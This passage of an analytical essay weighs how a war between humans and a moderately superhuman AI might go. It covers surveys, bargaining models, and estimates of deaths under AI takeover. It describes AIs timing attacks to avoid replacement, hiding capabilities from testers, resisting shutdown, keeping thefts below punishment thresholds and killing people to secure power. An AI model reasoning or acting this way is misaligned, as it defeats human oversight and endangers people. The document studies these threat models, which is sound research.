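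Some critics object that each side of an argument can pick the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the method shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low estimate. He calls his work rough and intends it as a starting point. That seems fair for estimates of extinction risk, where the alternative is often pure intuition.

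The method is much less useful for predicting a war, at least with these classes. Mammoths could not study humans, cut off their supplies or form alliances. The unequal wars that Arreguín-Toft studied would be a closer match, but both sides were human.

### Surveys and "p(doom)"

Two surveys from 2026 asked informed people about AI catastrophes, but neither asked whether an attempted takeover would succeed.

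For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July. Most had worked in government, some as generals or senior officials. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. This is the chance that a rogue AI will exist, not that it would defeat humans, and even a copy that hid on a stolen server for a week might count.

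The same people were less worried about mass deaths. Only 26% of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over ten million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. So they may expect people to survive most losses of control, or even reverse them. We can't calculate humanity's odds of victory from these answers, though, because the questions cover different periods and an AI could win without killing ten million people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, which may have attracted people already concerned about AI.

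For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is fairly close to a moderately superhuman AI with capable robots. But the estimates include deaths that don't result from a war, and they exclude takeovers that kill a tenth of people or fewer.

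Well-known figures in AI often give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. A September 2026 Axios round-up, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton said anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

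Even a careful p(doom) would be little help in predicting who would win. Two people could both report a p(doom) of about 10% and still disagree about the winner. One might think that an AI attack is 50% likely and would succeed 20% of the time, while the other thinks that an attack is only 11% likely but would succeed 90% of the time.

### Which AIs would choose to fight

An accurate estimate of how the average AI would do in a war could still be a poor guide to the wars that happened, because an AI that can choose when to fight will usually wait until it expects to win. Carlsmith makes a similar point about smaller acts of misbehaviour. Weak systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch and correct them, while more strategic systems can predict which attempts would fail and avoid them.

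By contrast, an AI may fight while it is still weak if its developer is about to replace it, as with Sotala's desperate AIs.

This *selection effect* can be large. In an invented example, weak and strong AIs are equally likely, and humans win 80% of wars against weak AIs and 10% against strong ones. If every AI fought, humans would win 45% of the wars. The table shows 1,000 such AIs, half weak and half strong, at different rates of attack.

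| What the AIs do | Weak AIs that attack | Strong AIs that attack | Wars | Wars humans win | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them fight | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Most wait until they are strong | 10% | 90% | 500 | 85 | 17% |
| Many weak ones fight to avoid replacement | 60% | 20% | 400 | 250 | 62.5% |

In the second row, for example, 50 weak AIs and 450 strong ones attack. Humans win 40 of the wars against weak AIs and 45 of the wars against strong ones, for a total of 85 out of 500. The AIs are equally capable in every row, so the results differ only because of which ones attack.

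Suppose a weak AI has a 20% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance in a year, but its developer might replace it before then. If r is the chance of replacement, waiting gives it a (1 − r) × 90% chance of winning, which is less than 20% when r is greater than about 78%. An AI that cared only about winning would therefore attack early only if replacement was at least that likely. A deal with humans could change the calculation.

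Humans can also affect which wars happen. If investigators find hidden AIs that are still weak and humans attack first, humans will be able to win a larger share of the wars. But investigators would probably miss the AIs that were best at hiding.

The wars might also not be independent of one another. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might behave well for years and then seek power after other AIs had disrupted civilisation enough to improve its chances. A weak AI's failed attack could create such an opportunity for a stronger one. But failed attacks could also lead governments to pass new laws, recall products and improve their defences, so that later AIs faced better-prepared opponents.

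The selection effect also makes past incidents hard to interpret. If weak AIs cause the first incidents, people may contain several in a row and become too confident. Carlsmith warns that incidents could then become rarer even if AIs were no safer, because the AIs had become better at predicting what people would catch. OpenAI's eventual success in stopping the Hugging Face agents is also weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI that hid and waited for a good moment.

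This assumes that AIs can judge their own chances, but an AI with no experience of war might judge them badly. If weak AIs were often overconfident and strong ones too cautious, humans would win more of the wars that occurred. If the AIs' judgements were no better than chance, weak and strong ones would attack equally often, and the average of 45% would be right after all.

### Which estimates can be compared

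The main estimates differ in almost every respect that matters.

| Source | Question | AI assumed | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in Kraus | Would humans lose a fight? | Smarter than all of humanity together | It exists and is hostile | Yes |
| Scharre, in BBC Science Focus | Could humans win a war? | Smarter than people, by an unstated amount | It declares war | Very unlikely |
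| Carlsmith | Will AIs permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070? | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | AIs seeking power have done over $1 trillion of damage | 40% |
| Freitas-Groff | What share of human resources will AI control? | Superhuman general AI | It exists | 5–60% |
| Freitas-Groff | Will AI cause human extinction by 2070? | Superhuman general AI | It exists | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 |
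| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Will AI operate outside human control within ten years? | Not specified | None | 33% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Will AI kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050? | Matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 | Rapid progress | 5% (median expert) |

None of these sources gives the odds of an open war with a moderately superhuman AI. The closest figure is Carlsmith's 40% chance that AIs defeat humanity once serious trouble has begun. It partly accounts for the selection effect, since by then the AIs have already chosen to act. But it also covers AIs that are more than moderately superhuman and takeovers without a war, and it is one person's guess from 2021.

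Yudkowsky and Soares, like Scharre, assess a fight against something more intelligent than people. Their agreement with Scharre adds little evidence about a moderately superhuman AI, because both assessments rely heavily on analogies in which one side has an enormous advantage. Those analogies wouldn't fit an AI with only a modest lead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios make a better comparison, because the same people answered the same question about both. The fivefold difference between their estimates for the two scenarios by 2050 suggests that experts think the danger depends strongly on how capable AI becomes. The estimates don't show how much of the increase comes from AIs being more likely to win and how much from more accidents or attacks.

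Answers of a few per cent by 2050 were common in both surveys, but the surveys asked about disasters of very different sizes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely ten million deaths were, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people. The practitioners' view that extinction is less than 1% likely fits within Freitas-Groff's range, but so would almost any answer below 17%.

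An average of the 40%, the 33% and the share of resources would have no clear meaning. A useful survey would have to specify how capable the AI was, how much hardware it controlled, whether it still needed human workers and how many AIs were helping the human side. It would also have to specify who started the war and why, since that alone changes humanity's chances from 17% to 62.5% in the invented example.

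## Fighting compared with a settlement

An AI that expected to win a war might still prefer a deal, because the war would destroy some of what it wanted. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist Fearon showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. This raises the question of why states sometimes fail to reach one. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs and humanity.

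### The bargaining range

Suppose the two sides are competing for a fixed stock of resources, and call the total 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p and the winner takes whatever is left. The fighting destroys a share d, the *cost of conflict*. On average, war is then worth

p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans.

These add up to only 1 − d. The missing d is what the two sides could save by making a deal.

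If p is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the AI expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from war and humans expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The AI does better with any settlement that gives it more than 0.24, and humans do better with any that leaves them more than 0.56, which means giving the AI less than 0.44. Both sides therefore do better than war with any settlement that gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44, which is the *bargaining range*. (Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), or 0.56, but humans would then keep only 0.44 and would do better by fighting. The correct formula is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).) The width of the range always equals d, so the range is wider when war would be more destructive.

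A weaker AI should settle for less. At p = 0.05 and the same d, war is worth only 0.04 to it. But a rogue AI owns nothing under current law and can expect people to shut it down if they find it. Unless humans offer it something, even a 5% chance of victory is better than what it has.

The two sides might also suffer very different losses. In an invented case, deaths and ruined cities would halve the value of anything humans won in a war, while an AI with no cities would lose only 5% of the value of its winnings. With p still at 0.3, war is worth 0.285 to the AI and 0.35 to humans, so the bargaining range for the AI's share now runs from 0.285 to 0.65. Peace is easier to reach than before, but humans might have to give up nearly two thirds of everything to get it.

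The model treats each side as a single decision-maker. In practice, many governments would have to agree on what to offer, and they might be slow to agree even when a good deal was available.

### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides can fail to reach a deal if each is too confident. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, while humans think its chance is only 10%. If d is 0.2, the AI will demand at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Humans expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so they will offer at most 0.28, which is less than the AI would accept.

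In general, a deal is impossible when the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than d / (1 − d).

| Cost of conflict | Disagreement that rules out a deal |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 percentage points |
| 30% | More than 43 percentage points |
| 50% | None is large enough |

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements, besides the lack of any earlier war and the difficulty of turning test scores into odds. Much of the fighting might be over computer networks and information, where armies have little experience. Biological and chemical weapons that kill people might not harm an AI. People also understand little about how an AI plans, and an AI might make decisions far faster than a human commander can read a report.

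Uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But Goldstein expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently, and he expects people to be overconfident. Some leaders may never accept that they could bargain with an AI, and would in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. Such leaders would offer at most d. If d is 0.2, an AI that gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning will prefer to fight.

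Bluffing makes this worse. Each side can get better terms by appearing stronger than it is, and neither would have much evidence to tell whether the other was bluffing.

Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, along with war games and more research into how AIs reach their decisions. The tests might not work, however, if the AI knows what people will do with the results. In a model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, humans halt any AI they know to be highly capable. A capable AI then hides its ability whenever hiding costs less than

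(1 − η)V,

where η is the chance that testers catch it and V is what it gains if humans let it continue. Even if testers catch 60% of attempts, hiding is worthwhile if it costs less than 40% of V. In this model, well-meaning AIs hide their ability too, so finding that an AI has hidden something does not show that it is hostile.

This kind of secrecy could easily lead to war. The AI would know its own strength, but humans would think it was weak and offer it very little. Mohseni recommends against deciding to halt an AI on the basis of its capability alone.

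### Power that shifts over time

War can also start when both sides agree about the odds, if those odds are about to change. Goldstein describes a two-round game. If the sides fight in the first round, the winner gets the resources of both rounds. If they make a deal, they bargain again in the second round, when the AI may be stronger.

To see how this works, suppose the resources are worth 1 in each round, both sides care equally about the two rounds, and war in the first round destroys the same share of both. Let the AI's chance of winning rise from 0.2 to 0.9, with d = 0.1. If humans attack now, they expect

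2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44.

If humans make peace, they can get at most 1 (everything) in the first round. In the second round, the AI could get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by fighting, so humans can keep at most 0.19. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.19 to humans, which is less than they expect from attacking, so they attack.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of conflict | War now, for humans | Best possible peace, for humans | Result |
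|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.19 | Humans attack |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.28 | Humans are indifferent |
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.36 | Peace is possible |

In the first row, both sides would do better with a deal than with an immediate war, if they kept to it. The AI could let humans have everything in the first round and promise them half in the second. Humans would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.36 it expects from an immediate war. But in the second round the AI could get 0.81 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep its promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but neither can rely on the other to honour it.

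States have fought over shifts in power before. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from overtaking it, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb. The rising side may also see an attack coming and strike first.

Goldstein thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem because its power could grow quickly and unpredictably. More computing power and data have steadily improved AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Slow shifts in power are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their deal gradually. After a sudden jump, the old deal could be a very poor match for the new balance of power.

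Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AIs can improve. If humans could hold p at 0.2 in the example, they would have no reason to attack. But the limit itself would be something to fight over. An AI would want to improve because that would help it achieve its goals, and any improvement a deal allowed would give it more power to demand a better deal later. An off switch raises the same difficulty, but with power shifting to humans, since an AI that agreed to one would give up much of its ability to resist.

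An off switch is also hard to share. Slantchev's lecture notes, *The Causes of War* (2005), list indivisible stakes as a separate reason why rational opponents might fight. Side payments can sometimes solve this problem. For example, humans might keep the switch but give the AI more computing power in return.

Slantchev's other addition to Goldstein's list is that peace can use up resources too, if each side has to keep guarding its networks and power stations against the other. If this took 25% of the total and a war would destroy only 20%, there would be no bargaining range, even if both sides agreed about the odds and could trust each other's promises.

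Mohseni considers a milder choice, in which humans can halt the AI's development and keep the deal they already have. They halt when they expect a worse deal later, even if continuing could have benefited everyone. In his worked example, these wasteful halts occur in 65% of the cases he tries when the AI cares only about its own goals. The share rises to 86% when the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, because the early deal is so good that humans don't want to risk losing it. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight rises above about 0.995. These percentages come from a grid of invented cases and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a moderately friendly AI would not necessarily solve the commitment problem.

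### Limits on escalation

Even after a war starts, both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein models this as a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but each player will cooperate only if the other seems likely to. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | Humans wage total war | Humans wage limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wages total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
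| **AI wages limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The AI does best by doing whatever it expects humans to do. If it expects them to hold back, it gets 0.4 by holding back too and 0.3 by waging total war. If it expects them to wage total war, it gets 0.1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, since at exactly 50% either choice is worth 0.2.

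Human enemies often get past this threshold without talking to each other. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on *focal points*, obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a river, a coastline, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. For example, an army may spare enemy cities partly because it wants the enemy to spare its own.

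Goldstein fears that a war with AIs would have few focal points, because AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. They may also hold no territory with clear borders, and distance would do little to separate the two sides, because an AI could act anywhere through networks.

He therefore suggests creating some symmetry in advance. People could keep military AIs clearly separate from civilian ones, or give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any fighting could focus on its borders. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for nuclear war, in which each side publishes a list of what it would destroy in return for each attack. Humans might match each of their cities with a particular cluster of AI computers.

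These ideas have drawbacks. An AI with its own territory could build factories and power stations there, which would help it overcome its dependence on people. Many data centres are in or near cities, so humans could not always carry out the threats on their list without harming themselves.

A lack of focal points is also a weaker cause of war than the other two. It makes a war more destructive once it begins, but fear of that destruction should make both sides keener to avoid war. In the bargaining model, a higher d widens the range of deals both sides would accept. The danger is greatest if leaders start a war expecting to keep it limited and then find that they can't.

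Goldstein's main argument assumes both sides act rationally, but real leaders may not. He notes that a government might blame AIs for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to create a similar distraction. Very fast AI decisions could also push human commanders into mistakes.

### Rights to trade and own property

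Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law makes war more likely. An AI company owns its AIs and will want to switch off or retrain one whose goals don't quite match its own. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the replacement is worth much more to the company. The AI has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once the company has changed them or shut it down. Its resistance then gives the company and the government a reason to act more forcefully.

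Salib and Goldstein describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are invented, and the AI's are listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **AI holds back** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be switched off would mostly move value from humans to the AI. In the table, peace is worth 6 in total, but each side would need at least 5 to give up attacking, so no division would satisfy both. Humans would also struggle to convince an AI that they would respect such a right as AIs became more powerful.

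Trade can increase the total payoff from peace. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use for its own purposes. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, each side gets 6 when both hold back, while attacking a side that holds back still yields only 5. Peace can then last, although each side would still attack if it expected the other to.

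A single treaty in which humans and AIs promised never to destroy each other would be hard to enforce, because the victims of a breach might not survive to go to court. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on billions of small deals that ordinary courts could enforce. Each deal would matter little by itself, but a war would end all future deals.

The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true for longer than many people expect, because even an AI that was better at everything could gain by leaving some work to people and spending its own time on more valuable tasks. The proposal fits a moderately superhuman AI fairly well, since such an AI would probably still need human workers.

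But trade could also shift power to the AI. An AI that could legally own property could openly buy servers and factories and hire people to run them. If this raised its chance of winning a war from 0.2 to 0.9, humans could have a reason to start one, even though the trade was meant to prevent war. The outcome would depend partly on whether the AI's gains from trade grew as quickly as its gains from conquest.

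Matthew Barnett similarly argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that strict control gives AIs with their own goals a reason to deceive people and escape, whereas legal freedom would let them pursue those goals openly. He has also argued that a rational AI would usually do better through compromise and trade than through conquest, even if it could win. War uses up resources and carries a risk of defeat. If humans are too weak to threaten the AI, it also has little to gain from defeating them.

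That last point holds only if humans stay weak, but they might build another AI with different goals, which could become a much more serious rival. An AI that hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system might also see even fifty years of rebuilding after a war as a small delay. And a legal right is worth little to an AI if a government can take its property away. If AIs came to own most of the world's wealth within a few years, voters might demand that governments take it, and the AIs might fight to prevent that.

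Barnett's case is stronger for an AI with moderate ambitions and poor odds. At p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, an AI that could securely own a third of the world's resources would have no reason to risk a war that would win it 24% of them on average. Under today's law, however, an AI could not securely own such a share.

### Whether a peaceful deal would leave people better off

A deal can be better than war for both sides and still leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. Bargaining gives each side at least what it would get if talks failed, and by then the AI may have made failure very bad for humans. Mohseni judges outcomes against life before AI instead of against war.

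In his model, humans get a share x of the world's resources, and their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx).

Here s is the productivity of resources in human hands, set at 1 for the time before AI. If new technology lets people do ten times as much with the same land and energy, s is 10. Before AI, humans held all the resources (x = 1), so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when sx = 1, which requires a share of 1/s.

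The other important quantity is γ, the cost that humans can impose on the AI if talks fail. Mohseni measures it as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources. Consider an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them. Everything it leaves to them reduces its own output, so it will give up a share of at most γ to avoid a conflict. A deal can then leave humans better off than before AI only if

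1/s < γ.

If s is 10, humans need more than 10% of the resources, so they must be able to reduce the AI's output by more than 10% of its maximum. When γ is 0.2, any deal that gives humans between 10% and 20% of the resources is acceptable to both sides. When γ is 0.05, the AI will give them at most 5%, and their welfare will be at most 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39.

Humans might still accept a small share. Suppose they would lose half of their original welfare if talks failed, leaving them with 0.32. Any share above about 3.8% would then be better for them than fighting. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 4% or 5% to a conflict, though humans would be at least 38% worse off, on this measure, than before anyone built the AI.

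Humans could also lose this protection over time. If they can destroy only a fixed amount of the AI's output, γ falls as the AI grows. A tenfold increase in what the AI could produce would reduce γ from 0.2 to 0.02, and s would then have to exceed 50. Whether people stay better off therefore depends on how fast the AI grows relative to the technology available to humans.

An AI that depends on people would lose more by fighting. Mohseni adds to γ the share of output the AI would lose without human help. If that share is 30% and γ is 5%, the AI might give up as much as 35% of the resources for a deal, well above the 10% that humans need when s is 10. This case is much closer to that of a moderately superhuman AI that still relies on people to run mines and power stations.

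Even then, humans might not get a good deal. An AI that could hold out longer or make firmer threats might give people only enough to keep them working. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, a deal could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, even if the AI cared nothing for people. But bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. He warns that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

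Mohseni argues that this limits what legal rights can achieve. A right to trade helps while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the law, but the gains from trade shrink towards zero as the AI stops needing people. Courts could still protect humans after that, but only if somebody enforced their decisions. If another AI enforced them, that protection would depend on what the AI cared about.

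Mohseni partly agrees with Barnett that an AI with no need for humans might leave them alone. People would lose nothing if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they had. But it could hurt them without violence, for example by outbidding them for land and energy. He concludes that trade can give people time to make AIs care about human welfare but can't replace that work.

His conclusion depends on several assumptions that he does not try to prove, including that AIs will need humans less and less as they improve. If new kinds of work that only humans could do kept appearing, humans would keep some of their bargaining power.

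### Punishing an AI that steals

The economist Thompson (2026) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, humans can ignore the theft or accept a loss to punish the AI, for example by fining it, cutting its electricity or taking away its internet access.

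The AI would rather steal than buy if it could avoid punishment, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. It will therefore buy if it expects humans to punish theft, which they will do only if punishing it harms them less than the theft does. Suppose the AI wants zinc, and stealing it would do humans 50 units of harm. If punishing the theft would do them 30 units of harm, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it would do them 80, they will do nothing, so the AI steals the zinc.

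This is a serious problem for the most drastic ways of fighting a rogue AI. A government would be unlikely to shut down the internet over a stolen shipment of zinc, so threatening to do so would deter only much larger crimes. An AI might keep each theft small enough to escape punishment. Thompson's example has only one round, though, and in a longer contest humans might punish small thefts to discourage bigger ones, even when the punishment hurt humans more than the theft did. Preparing for internet shutdowns would also help, because cutting an AI's connections would then disrupt people's lives less, which would make the threat more credible.

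Thompson then considers an AI too strong for anyone to punish. If people can move to areas run by rival AIs, each AI has a reason to take less so that people stay. If one AI controls everything, it still has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, just as a sensible dictator taxes subjects instead of ruining them.

This works only if the AI is patient. Suppose it could take 100 units this year by seizing everything, but only 10 in each later year because people would have little left to work with. By taxing them, it could take 40 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, taxing is better when

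δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

or when δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they don't age. But an AI that had a 50% chance of being replaced each year would value next year's income at no more than half of this year's, so it would seize everything now. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more destructive.

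Even an AI that could rob people only once might have to pay them. People could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive, leaving almost nothing to steal, until the AI paid in advance for the zinc it wanted. If the AI valued the future delivery at 100 and could get 70 immediately by ignoring humans, it would pay as long as it discounted the delivery by no more than 30%. This would work only if everyone kept to the strategy and the AI could not force people to work.

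Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. His argument is most convincing for a moderately superhuman AI, which people might still be able to punish. Under a stronger AI, people could avoid the worst outcome and still have very bad lives. Thompson accepts that an AI in control might keep people as slaves, although he expects it to feed and educate them if that made them more productive.

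All of these protections except punishment depend on the AI wanting what people produce. If robots could supply everything it needed, it would lose nothing when people fled or stopped working. Thompson suggests that humans could then pay it to limit the harm it did them, but they would need to own something it still wanted.

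## How many people would die under each ending

Nearly all published estimates of deaths assume that the AI has won. They therefore cover only two of the six possible endings, extinction and an AI victory with survivors, and are of little use for a war that humans win with heavy losses.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of the people alive at the time "in expectation" and would be about 25% likely to cause extinction. The 50% is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, so it doesn't mean that about half of humanity would probably die. The average would be the same if a takeover had an even chance of killing everyone or no one.

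He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His definitions are broad. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them so much, without their informed consent, that they are effectively someone else. He also counts any extinction the takeover causes within 300 years, so many of the deaths could come long after the fighting ended.

Greenblatt divides the deaths among three causes. The largest is *industrial expansion*. Once in power, the AIs or their successors might build so much so quickly that they boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. He thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive. But he thinks sparing people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce what an AI spreading through space could eventually reach by well under a billionth, so even a very slight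 wish to keep people alive might save them.

He puts the chance of at least a slight motivation at about 85%. It could come from the AI's own preferences or from trade with others who cared about humans, such as aliens the AI might meet. A slight motivation might still fail, for which he allows 20%. The AIs could be impatient, or locked in an industrial race with one another, or they might simply never get round to such a small priority. That leaves a chance of

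0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

that a slight motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt then adjusts for AIs that care much more about people and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance of extinction.

The second cause is *active hostility*, where the AI wants to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. An AI might develop strange preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. The third is *the takeover itself*, where killing people helps the AI seize or keep power. This includes deaths from failed attempts along the way.

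| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Active hostility | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |

If the three risks of extinction are independent, the total is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%, close to the 25% he gives. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. The overall average is then

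0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

He doesn't explain the 35%, but a rough reconstruction gives 36%. Apart from extinction, expansion kills an average of about 14% of people, or 16% when averaged over only the 85% of takeovers where expansion doesn't cause extinction. The same adjustment to the takeover deaths gives 20/95, or 21%. If hostility kills another 3% and the causes are independent, 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, of people survive all three and 36% die.

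Greenblatt's estimates have changed over time. In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people, then cut this to about 20%. In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He did not publish a new total.

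### Whether the winner would spare people

Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them all. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than guarding against that forever. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and he argues that the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around.

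The essay covers only indifferent AIs. Soares also believes that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals, but he doesn't try to prove that in the essay.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He estimated the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of total resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on protecting nature or honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference about humans would determine whether the AI killed them.

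Christiano thought that if AI took over, the chance of billions of people dying was more like 50% than 99%. He has separately put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, which also implies a 50% chance of that if a takeover happens.

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who likes peaches far more than apples spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with humans to one without them, but want an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a tiny fixed share of its resources, however much it had. He thinks that kind of caring is fairly natural, since most people wouldn't wipe out a planet of aliens for its materials if sparing it took so small a share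 of what they had. Other readers thought humans were a poor guide to what an AI would want. No experiment has come close to testing this, because no AI has controlled resources on that scale.

Much of this argument is about an AI that could enclose the Sun, which is far beyond a moderately superhuman one. But a moderately superhuman AI would have to worry about a rival AI from the start. It would also have too few agents to assign several guards to every human, which another reader pointed out a superintelligent civilisation could do with a trivial share of its resources. In the earlier example, a rogue AI with a fifth of the world's hardware ran 7 to 34 million agents, so each would have to watch about 240 to 1,200 people. A common rule of thumb for military occupations is one soldier for every 50 people. AI agents don't sleep, so the comparison isn't exact, but an AI this short of guards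 would have more reason to kill.

### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to kill more people while taking power. A very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans without harming them, perhaps by disarming them and watching for any attempt to build a rival. Christiano suggests that a weaker one might threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threats. It might also have no reliable way to stop people from fighting back except to kill them.

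Suppose an AI can raise its chance of winning by killing 30% of humanity. It will refrain only if it values those lives more than the improvement in its odds.

| AI | Chance of winning without the killing | Chance with it | Value it must place on those lives to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately superhuman | 60% | 75% | More than 15% of the value of winning |
| Much stronger | 99.9% | 99.99% | More than 0.09% |
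| Overwhelmingly strong | All but one in a billion | Certain | More than a billionth |

The slight motivation that might protect people from industrial expansion would therefore not protect them during a close war. Greenblatt himself thinks that only a large motivation, such as human survival being one of the AI's main aims, would greatly reduce deaths from the takeover.

One of Greenblatt's readers went further and argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would nearly always want to kill almost everyone once it had enough robots, because people could otherwise launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Readers objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule and trading partners who won't impose sanctions, while an AI might want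 neither.

That objection is fair for an AI with a complete robot workforce, but a moderately superhuman AI would probably still need human workers and allies.

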